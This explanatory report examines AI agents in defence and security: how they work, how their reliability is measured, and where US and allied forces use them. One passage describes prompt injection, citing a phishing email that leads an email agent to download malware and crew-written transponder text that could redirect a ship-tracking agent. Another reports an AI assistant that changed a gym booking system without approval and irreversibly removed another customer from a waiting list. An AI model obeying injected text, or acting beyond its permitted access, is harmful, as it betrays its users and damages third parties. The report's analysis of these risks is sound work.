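# AI agents in national security: how autonomy affects what defence and security users can rely on

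## What an AI agent is and what relying on one means

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools, memory and a control loop, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person specifying each one. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. Tools are software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, sending a message or running a program. Defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence and cyber agencies are adopting agents for planning, intelligence analysis, battle management and cyber work. Agents are attractive because they can do work that nobody has time to direct step by step. But this independence also makes it harder to predict what an agent will do, and so to know how far a commander or an analyst can rely on it.

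Rickli and Knappe (2026) acknowledge in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that agentic AI has no generally agreed definition. They distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving each one. Agency is how far it can reach goals in complex surroundings with little supervision. A thermostat has some autonomy but almost no agency. Software agents that plan and act by hand-written rules have existed for decades. Newer agents are built around a language model, so a user can state a goal in ordinary words and the system can handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule.

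### The agent loop

Suppose a staff officer in a naval headquarters asks for an updated picture of the ships in a stretch of sea. A control program, called the orchestrator, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and whatever the agent has stored from earlier work, then sends it all to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or one or more tool calls, which are structured requests to run specific software.

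Here the model returns two calls, one for the latest radar tracks and one for the position reports that merchant ships broadcast by transponder. Neither call depends on the other, so the orchestrator can run both at once. It adds the results to the task's memory and calls the model again. The model's input now includes a radar contact that matches no transponder report, and the model returns a call for recent reports from a patrol aircraft. The aircraft has identified a fishing boat. The orchestrator adds this to the memory and calls the model again, and the model returns a written summary instead of another tool call. The loop ends and the officer reads the summary. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the same alternation of reasoning and tool steps as a representative design for agents.

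Nobody instructed the agent to query the aircraft. It did so because of what the radar had returned, and a different radar picture would have led it to take a different step. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning steps, tool calls and results. An officer who reads only the final summary doesn't see the steps that led to it.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a system. The model interprets the situation and selects the next action. Memory holds the working context of the current session, anything the agent keeps across sessions, and the collections of data it draws on. Tools are the functions the agent may call, which can include sensors and other military systems. The orchestrator runs the loop and can hand parts of the task to subagents. The operator interface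 lets the officer state what is wanted, watch the work and override it.

An agent's autonomy depends as much on the permissions and checkpoints around the model as on the model itself, so the same parts can give a person more or less control. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum background* describes two arrangements, in which an agent's actions either run to completion or wait in a queue for approval. A headquarters could let the ship agent read every feed freely but require an officer's approval for any request that would move an aircraft.

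### Chatbots, scripts and weapons

A chatbot given the officer's request could explain how to read a radar plot or summarise a report the officer pasted in, but it could not gather information itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for a person to use, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and acts. Some products fall in between. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes an enhanced chatbot that can reach external tools but has no persistent memory, long-range planning or continuing feedback from its surroundings.

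Scripted automation would fetch the radar tracks, fetch the transponder reports, merge them and print the result, in that order every time. It would leave the odd contact unexplained unless a programmer had foreseen the case. Some systems fall between scripts and agents. *Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent designs, reports that many production systems now use explicit workflow graphs, in which developers fix the permitted steps and the transitions between them, and the model makes only the local choices. Developers can then require approval at a chosen point and trace faults more easily, but the system loses some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. A buyer can therefore tell little from the word "agentic" alone about where a product falls in this range.

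Autonomous weapons are a separate category. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Neither definition requires a language model. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

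The ship agent does not select targets or fire weapons. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so much of the work agents do in planning, intelligence and cyber operations falls outside its approval process. Yet a picture of ships can influence what a commander decides to attack. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and Just Security noted at the time that it was unclear how the directive would apply to agents that plan and propose courses of action.

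### Command and control

Keeping track of ships is part of command and control, in which a commander exercises authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control adjusts those conditions as the situation changes. The ship agent is formally a decision-support system, which means it offers information or options and leaves the decision to a person.

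In practice the division is less clear. Richard and colleagues use an older framework that describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Agents can change all three without anyone ordering it. When the ship agent queries the patrol aircraft but not a submarine's sonar, it decides part of what the commander will know, a choice a watch officer might otherwise have made.

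### Three levels and seven properties

Evidence about reliability can come from three levels. The model is the AI system that interprets text and selects actions. The agent is that model plus its memory, tools and orchestrator. The deployed system is the agents and operators in their organisation. For the ship picture, a test of the model might check whether it reads a contact report correctly. A test of the agent would check whether it queries the right sensors over a whole trajectory. Only a test of the deployed system could reveal that an officer coming on watch mistakes the agent's inferences for sightings because the inherited picture does not separate the two.

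Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. Developers cannot yet interpret a model's internal mechanisms, so they mostly observe its behaviour on selected inputs, and any problems they miss carry over to the agent. The agent's loop adds further difficulties because each output becomes the next input. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, therefore recommends measuring the entire trajectory and not just the final result. In the deployed system, agents that hand work to one another raise the tempo, so a failure reaches the commander's picture of the situation sooner.

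Richard and colleagues list seven properties that set agents apart from the systems that military testers are used to:

- Persistent memory: the agent keeps information across sessions and changes of operator, so the agent in use may no longer match the one that testers examined.
- Flexible objectives: the agent adjusts its priorities as circumstances change, without explicit instruction, and its new goals may depart from the assigned ones.
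- Expanding integration: the set of platforms, databases and tools that the agent works with can grow after deployment beyond the certified configuration.
- Open-ended actions: new actions arise from reasoning toward a goal, so designers cannot list them all beforehand, and the limits of the agent's authority often stay unclear.
- Self-directed information seeking: the agent selects which sources to query and so shapes the information it works from.
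- Variation that accumulates: because each step feeds the next, small differences grow along the trajectory, and identical requests can end in substantially different answers.
- Delegation: an orchestrator hands tasks to subagents, often in ordinary language, so that one agent's output becomes another's input.

These features also make agents worth having. If the navy froze the ship agent's memory in the state that testers had examined, the test results would stay current, but the agent would carry nothing over from one watch to the next. The list of features comes from definitions that recur in the research literature. The argument that they make testing harder rests mainly on reasoning and includes no experiments on military agents, so it gives grounds for expecting difficulty but doesn't measure how much.

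### Reliance and its five components

A user may rely on a system for a stated task, under stated conditions, only as far as the evidence supports it. An officer might have good grounds to rely on the ship agent to list merchant traffic in peacetime, when every feed is working, but none to rely on it to pick out warships while an opponent jams the radar. The Department of Defense, which became the Department of War in September 2025, set a similar limit in its 2020 AI principles, which require a "reliable" capability to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses throughout its life. Testers may set out the evidence in an assurance case, which links claims about a system to the observations that support them rather than to users' confidence in it.

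The evidence has to cover five different qualities: average success, consistency, predictability, correctability and security.

Average success is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly, and it is the figure that benchmarks usually report. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. Imagine two agents that each handle ten kinds of request equally often and each succeed 90% of the time. Agent A succeeds nine times in ten on every kind. Agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. An officer can learn B's weakness and do that job by hand, while A may fail on anything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, capture the difference with a score for outcome consistency:

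C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, p is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts at one task, and the sum runs over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 0.64 and Agent B scores 1, although their average success rates are the same.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 assistant problems that require web browsing and file handling, and from 26 verified tasks in τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. All the models had low outcome consistency. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models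 also coped better with simulated technical faults than with reworded instructions, which would matter in a headquarters where each watch officer phrases the same order differently. Neither benchmark resembles military work, and the team used only one agent design for each. The results therefore show that an agent's success rate and its consistency can differ, but not how much they would differ in operations at sea.

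Predictability is whether a user can tell in advance, or at least at the time, when the agent is likely to be wrong. It depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that attached 90% confidence to every ship report and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help the officer choose which reports to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

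Correctability is whether a person can stop the agent, redirect it or undo what it has done. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats recoverability and governability as additional requirements for systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory. The American principles of 2020 include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said organisations should be able to review an agent's actions and, where necessary, reverse them, as well as switch it off.

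GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident from the following month that illustrates why. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Because the assistant had done what its user requested, a benchmark that checked only whether the user got the booking would have counted this as a success.

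Because some failures cannot be reversed, the harm they cause also needs separate attention. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a rule violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that broke a rule on 1% of tasks, each time with the most severe consequences on their scale, would still score 0.99. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

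An agent is secure if its other qualities hold up against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. The Princeton measurements cover natural variation and incidental faults but not deliberate attack, so a high score is not evidence of security. In one such attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The ship agent is vulnerable in a similar way, because crews type some of the text in their own transponder broadcasts. Consistency may even help the attacker, since a trick that works once on a consistent agent is likely to work again.

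How much of each quality a user needs depends on what checks the agent's output goes through before it takes effect. Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The five countries' cyber agencies gave stricter advice in May 2026, telling organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the same document, they noted that these systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities.

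## Where defence and security bodies use AI agents

American defence organisations have publicly described AI agents in office work, planning, battle management and cyber defence. Staff use the office tools every day, and two regional headquarters have been testing agents for planning. The cyber agents work on a live Army network. Officials and suppliers use the word "agent" even for software that may only answer questions, so a programme's name is weak evidence of how autonomous its software is.

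### Office work

GenAI.mil, the Department of War's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT were added in August 2026, while a contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude out. The department has approved Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified information but not for classified information. Users can chat, upload files and build custom versions of ChatGPT for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms.

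Officials and suppliers give conflicting figures for how many people use the portal. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and estimated that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Google Public Sector's promotional page, *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, gives 1.7 million daily users, which is Mazol's figure for everyone who had ever used the portal.

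Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed a still higher count to a top official. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on, so the officials probably counted different things or used data from different dates. Mazol's figure of half a million is the most useful guide to regular use, because he separated habitual users from people who had only tried the portal.

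The speed of growth is also uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, said the rise took six months. Michael likewise dated the 80,000 figure to December 2025. Mazol, however, dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier, when staff relied on models the department had built itself.

Counts of agents vary even more. A senior official said in April 2026 that staff had created 100,000 of them. In May the department's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). By November a Google-sponsored Defense One page, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, put the total above half a million. Part of the gap may arise because some counts include every agent created and others only those still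 in use. The official figures are also months older, so they neither confirm nor refute Google's total.

None of these totals measures autonomy. Stanley's two examples were agents that search the US Code, the compilation of federal law, and agents that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. In both cases a person asks a question, receives an answer that a chatbot with document search could also provide, and decides what to do with it. The harm from an error depends on the question. A clerk can correct a mistake on a travel form, but wrong advice on the law of armed conflict could influence an attack.

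Because staff can build agents themselves, the department may also struggle to know which agents it has. A defence intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* welcomed that freedom but said that governing all the agents would be nearly impossible. The official was describing the wider department and did not work on the targeting project that the article covered. Mazol said the department would extend commercial models to its secret and top secret networks, where an agent's mistakes could expose or distort more sensitive material.

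Some offices use agents to inform larger decisions. Vincent (2026) reported in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* that a joint counter-drone task force uses them in purchasing. Because the buying process is slow, people have more time to find an error in the agents' advice than they would in combat.

### The classification pilot

In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of using AI to decide what information should be classified. Lawrence and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the trial would begin within six months. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, a set of AI-aided tools the Air Force developed.

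Hundreds of officials have authority to make original classification decisions, which determine for the first time whether information needs protection and at what level. An August notice to industry attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to their manual methods. The department also has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. If the trial succeeds, Feinberg wants the system to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. That wording does not make clear whether an official would still approve each decision. It is also unclear whether ACME is an agent, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models it would use.

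Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thought automation could reduce over-classification and help allies share information, but warned that software could misclassify material faster than people do. Even correct decisions can cause harm, because an adversary may infer a secret from several releases that are each harmless alone. Officials cannot undo the release of a secret once an adversary has read it, whereas they can downgrade an over-classified document later.

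### Planning

Thunderforge is a prototype for large-scale military planning. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead the work with Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge's first users were to be the headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) listed the intended tasks as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment.

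American joint planning has seven steps, and a theatre-level plan can take up to two years. Staff develop several courses of action, or alternative ways to carry out the mission, and a commander chooses among them. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) explains that Thunderforge combines agents with physics-based simulations. Planners use the agents to develop courses of action, test them in simulation and revise them as conditions change, but the commander still makes the decision. In January 2026 Scale AI said that testing was under way at both headquarters.

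The agents can influence that decision well before it reaches the commander. If an agent underestimates how much cargo a port can handle and drops every plan that depends on that port, the commander may compare the remaining plans carefully and still never learn that a better one existed. Planning at least leaves staff time to question such an assumption, if they can see it.

Scale AI also advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time" in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page promoting the company's e-book. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays a narrower claim from Breaking Defense. According to that claim, independent tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

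Mission analysis is one of the seven steps. If it took a fifth of the total planning time, finishing it 36% faster would shorten the whole process by about 7%. The public accounts leave out who the testers were, how many teams took part and how quality was judged. Until the original test is public, the 36% figure is best treated as a contractor's claim.

Small Wars Journal published a separate experiment on mission analysis, in which 14 students followed standard Army methods while two students built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to do the same job. The experimenters presented their findings as a blueprint for faster analysis. But they compared one large team with one small one, so individual skill, or the effort of coordinating 14 people, could explain part of any gap between the teams' results.

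Stanley also told Congress in May that the digital office and European Command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative to improve decisions and automate processes. He described it as a next step after the command's shared data systems.

### Battle management and targeting

Agent Network uses agents to help with decisions that commanders may have to make within minutes. Defense One reported that the Department of War unveiled the project in January 2026 with its new AI strategy, and the department announced the launch later. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's digital office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.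 Palantir provides command-and-control software, and a newer company, Lumbra, provides technology for coordinating agents.

The department promised to test the system during development and fielding, so the launch is not evidence that commanders already rely on it daily. It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Under that arrangement, the agents can begin looking without a request, but a person must choose a target and order an attack.

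This does limit the agents' authority, but only at the end of the process. If the agents scan 1,000 reports and present three options, the commander approves one, but nobody has approved the agents' decision to leave out everything else. The promise of "within seconds" refers to how fast options appear, while the time a commander has to check them depends on the situation and the headquarters' own rules.

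Scale AI is developing a system, which it calls agentic alerting, that would act more freely. An agent would watch sensor data for anything unusual, and could then point a camera at the location or send a drone there without waiting for a person. It could also lower the priority of data from elsewhere to save bandwidth. The agent would not select targets, but a false alarm could draw sensors away from a real threat. In January 2026, Scale AI expected the system to come online soon.

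Some of the best-known speed claims in battle management come from tools that may not be agents. Breaking Defense reported an Air Force finding that AI made a command staff's decisions seven times faster in a Las Vegas wargame, the first in a series of experiments called DASH. The tools followed an Air Force model that breaks battle management decisions into parts, and developers wrote many of them during the event. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that teams of people and software improved in both speed and accuracy at the third experiment, in September 2025. These results support using software to help battle managers, but they do not show how well an agent would do if it chose its own steps.

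### Cyber defence

Unlike a planning agent, which produces a recommendation, a cyber agent can act directly on the network it defends. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build cyber agents, with an initial staff of nearly a dozen. The task force began with a few roles, including data engineers and exploitation analysts. By October it had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team (a unit that defends military networks) made of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). This means the Army has assigned roles to agents, but not necessarily that agents fill all of them in operations yet.

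The task force introduces its agents in stages. Staff train an agent and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage working systems. They later allow it onto the Army's part of the Defense Department network. People check its work there and retrain it before moving to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said staff treat each agent like a human operator at a basic level and loosen its guardrails as it learns.

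Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". The task force was then about six months old, and its agents had narrow roles under close supervision. Their record is encouraging for that work but offers little evidence of how they would behave with fewer guardrails. Even these roles go beyond the five countries' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

The comparison with a human recruit also has limits. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) similarly argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates and qualify them on real missions. Nichols, who runs his own agents as a hobby, also cites test results from the evaluation group METR that complicate the analogy. One Claude model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task rated at 30 hours of work, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had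 solved. A supervisor can usually assume that a person who does the harder job can do the easier one, but each new permission for an agent needs evidence from the particular task it covers.

The Army plans to expand this work. In a separate effort, Project Griffin, it wants to use a group of cooperating agents to defend its networks against AI-backed attacks. It received more than 100 proposals, narrowed them to ten and then two, and planned to announce the awards in mid-October. Task Force Lexington is also sharing its tools with other military cyber organisations, so a fault in one tool could affect those organisations too.

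### The Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury against Iran in February 2026, and officials say AI played a large part in it. Stanley told Congress that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Maven grew out of a 2017 project that used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to search drone video. It now shows satellite images, radar, ship positions and intelligence on one screen. The War Data Platform prepares and shares the data.

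Stanley named no language model or agent in his account of the strikes, though he didn't rule out a role for language models somewhere in the software. The 13,000 targets are therefore evidence of how widely the forces used Maven and its data, not of what agents can do. Harper lists more than 100,000 Maven users by September, up from over 50,000 in Stanley's May statement, but a count of users doesn't show which functions they rely on.

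Stanley said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East command had fallen from weeks to hours. The two measures may refer to different stages of the process. He didn't define when either period began or ended, and he gave no error rate, so readers cannot tell how much checking took place in the shorter time.

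Transportation Command provides clearer evidence of AI working with text during the war. The command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, placed data specialists beside its operators when the fighting began. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), based on an interview with the command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, reports that the specialists built about 33 applications in two weeks.

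One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect operations, such as cables about restrictions on bases or overflight. It looked for relevant material and produced reports without being asked each time. The team also used the tool on 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements. When the commander asked what had happened overnight, it produced a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said that preparing such a summary had previously taken four or five people hours.

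The tool had some autonomy because it could search continuously, but it only produced reports, and people still decided where to send aircraft. If it missed a cable, they could plan a flight through airspace that another country had closed. Samuelson's figures measure the time saved, not whether the summaries included everything that mattered.

### Allies and other armed forces

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) states that European defence ministries experimented heavily with language models but turned few of the trials into operational systems. Scale AI sells agents as the remedy, so it has a reason to stress the failures of earlier tools. It has no such reason to play down its American work, which makes its description of the American agent systems as pilots more credible. The paper also calls these systems "already working" in combatant commands, but that phrase could describe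 a pilot too.

NATO ACT, the alliance's command for developing future capabilities, tested the planning tool Onebrief on unclassified scenarios and received an evaluation report. The command describes the project as an assessment of "an IT or AI tool", so the trial is evidence of NATO's interest in digital planning but doesn't establish that NATO planners used an agent.

Ukrainian software is more clearly tied to combat but is a weaker example of an AI agent. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* opens with an intelligence officer near Bakhmut using a platform called Vezha and Avengers, which has processed terabytes of drone footage and tagged thousands of targets. The scene may be an illustration rather than an account of a real night. Either way, the platform uses computer vision to tag what is in the video, which does not require software to plan or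 choose its own next steps.

Scale AI's January paper describes China as racing to build forces in which "command brains" and autonomous swarms leave American commanders less time to decide. Scale AI is a supplier, and it presents this as a reason for the United States to buy agents quickly. The paper describes China's ambitions but does not show which systems Chinese units use.

### Autonomy and the cost of an error

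The table runs from least to most autonomy. The ranking is a judgement based on public descriptions, and the consequences listed are those of an error that nobody catches in time. The classification pilot comes last because the Pentagon has not made clear how much its system will decide.

| Use | Status in late 2026 | What the software does | What a person decides | Autonomy | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
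| Staff-built agents on GenAI.mil | Daily use | Answers questions and drafts documents on request | Whether to use the result | Low | Usually low, but high for advice on the use of force |
| Thunderforge | On trial at two headquarters | Helps develop and simulate courses of action | Which plan to adopt | Low to moderate | High, with time to correct it |
| Transportation Command's reporting tool | Used in the Iran war | Searches cables and movement data, then writes reports | Where and when to move forces | Moderate | Moderate to high |
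| Agent Network | Launched, with testing promised | Scans continuously and presents options | Which targets to select and strike | Moderate | Very high, with little time to correct it |
| Agentic alerting | In development | Redirects sensors and changes data priorities | How to respond to an alert | High | High, if a real threat goes unwatched |
| Task Force Lexington | Limited work on a live Army network | Carries out assigned cyber tasks | Which tasks and permissions to add | High within narrow limits | High, if it disrupts a network or misses an intruder |
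| ACME classification pilot | Announced, due to start within six months | Helps manage classification decisions | Unclear | Unclear | Very high, if it releases a secret |

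## How errors build up over many steps

A planning or cyber agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees its result, and an error at any one of them can spoil the task. The simplest estimate of that risk assumes that every step has the same probability of success, p, and that no step affects another. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete 50-step tasks 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, or make one error in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred.

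The same arithmetic helps to explain why agents can improve quickly on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, compared with 138 steps at 99.5%. This half-point improvement halves the error rate, which doubles the length of task the agent can attempt with the same chance of success.

### Repair and shared causes

The formula treats every error as final, but an agent can sometimes detect a mistake and fix it. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors before they do harm, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of success over 50 steps then rises from 61% to about 90%.

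Agents recover most easily from faults they can see. When Rabanser and colleagues injected technical faults into their tests with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as they had without them. An agent that receives an error message can retry or use another source. But if it misreads a ship's name, it gets no error message and treats the wrong name as fact in the next step.

Kirgis (2025), a member of the same Princeton team, analysed 2,184 trajectories and reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. This may be partly because problems with easily checked answers are also easier to solve. Military staff cannot test a campaign plan the way a programmer tests a program by running it.

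An outside check can also stop errors from accumulating. Suppose the 50-step task, at 99% per step, is divided into five stretches of ten steps, and after each stretch a checker catches every error and allows one retry. A stretch succeeds at the first attempt 90% of the time and within two attempts 99% of the time, so the whole task succeeds about 96% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because real checkers miss some errors and a second attempt may go wrong for the same reason as the first.

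When errors share a cause, steps are not independent, and errors that cluster in the same tasks make average success higher than the formula predicts. An agent that misunderstood 1% of its orders, got every step of those tasks wrong and made no other errors would succeed on 99% of steps. It would also complete 99% of 50-step tasks, whereas the formula predicts 61%.

Repeating a task is a less useful safeguard when the runs tend to make the same errors. If three independent runs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and their agreement gives the user false reassurance. Separate agents built on one model can also share mistakes.

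One error may also make the next more likely. Richard and colleagues cite evaluations of long tasks in which agents failed through small mistakes, long detours and changes of strategy rather than a single wrong answer. When this happens, the success rate per step falls as the task goes on, and short tests overstate what the agent can do over longer ones. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and testers have to run the agent through whole tasks to find out which.

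### Average success and consistency

Even an accurate success rate for whole tasks can mislead someone who uses an agent repeatedly. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding on eight independent runs in a row. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves on every one of k attempts. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the same agent would score almost 100% over eight runs. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best, but it is the wrong measure for a watch officer who receives one answer and acts on it.

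In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka, a company that sells data for AI development, tested 18 models on routine business tasks, with each model attempting each task five times. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks on all five runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights, solved 33%.

Real agents are consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who sees one success cannot tell whether the agent always completes that task or only sometimes does.

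Richard and colleagues illustrate the military consequence with an agent that develops a campaign over a long planning cycle. It assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate subagents. Two staffs give it the same problem and receive different plans, although neither has made a mistake. One plan may also take longer to produce than the other.

Each plan may be sound, so an officer who reviews only one could find nothing wrong. Problems would arise if the two staffs had to act together and, for example, both plans relied on the same transport aircraft on the same day. To judge the agent itself, testers would have to give it the same problem many times and measure how much its plans vary. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how large that variation would be.

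Some variation between runs is useful. A staff developing courses of action wants different options, and Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about brainstorming tools. But the staff also needs a consistent estimate of how much fuel a given convoy will burn. A headquarters therefore has to decide which outputs must stay the same from run to run.

Turning off randomness is not enough to make an agent behave the same way on every run. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. The Princeton team set it to zero wherever a model allowed it, but runs can still differ at that setting because of rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load.

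### Reliability and capability

The Princeton team built twelve measures of reliability and grouped them under four headings drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost a similar amount | Five runs of every task |
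| Robustness | Whether success survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Injected faults, altered formats and five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | A confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are | A language model that reviews the record of each run |

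Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages each agent's results over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent was not the most accurate, with an accuracy of 74.6%. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it failed so regularly. A high consistency score is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know the success rate.

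The most accurate agent's confidence ratings were little better than chance at separating its correct results from its wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so they would barely help a supervisor decide which results to check.

All the agents varied more from run to run in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they chose. This makes their work harder to audit, because a reviewer has no standard sequence to compare it with. Order can also change what an action means, as when an agent checks whether the airspace is open only after sending a drone.

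Several models did markedly worse on GAIA's web research tasks, which can be approached in many ways, when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead an agent into a different search, and that later steps then compound the misunderstanding. Most of the leading models coped better with rewording on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are valid. Defence users might therefore gain reliability by restricting what an agent can do.

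The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy again rose faster than reliability, which improved slightly on τ-bench but did not improve for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

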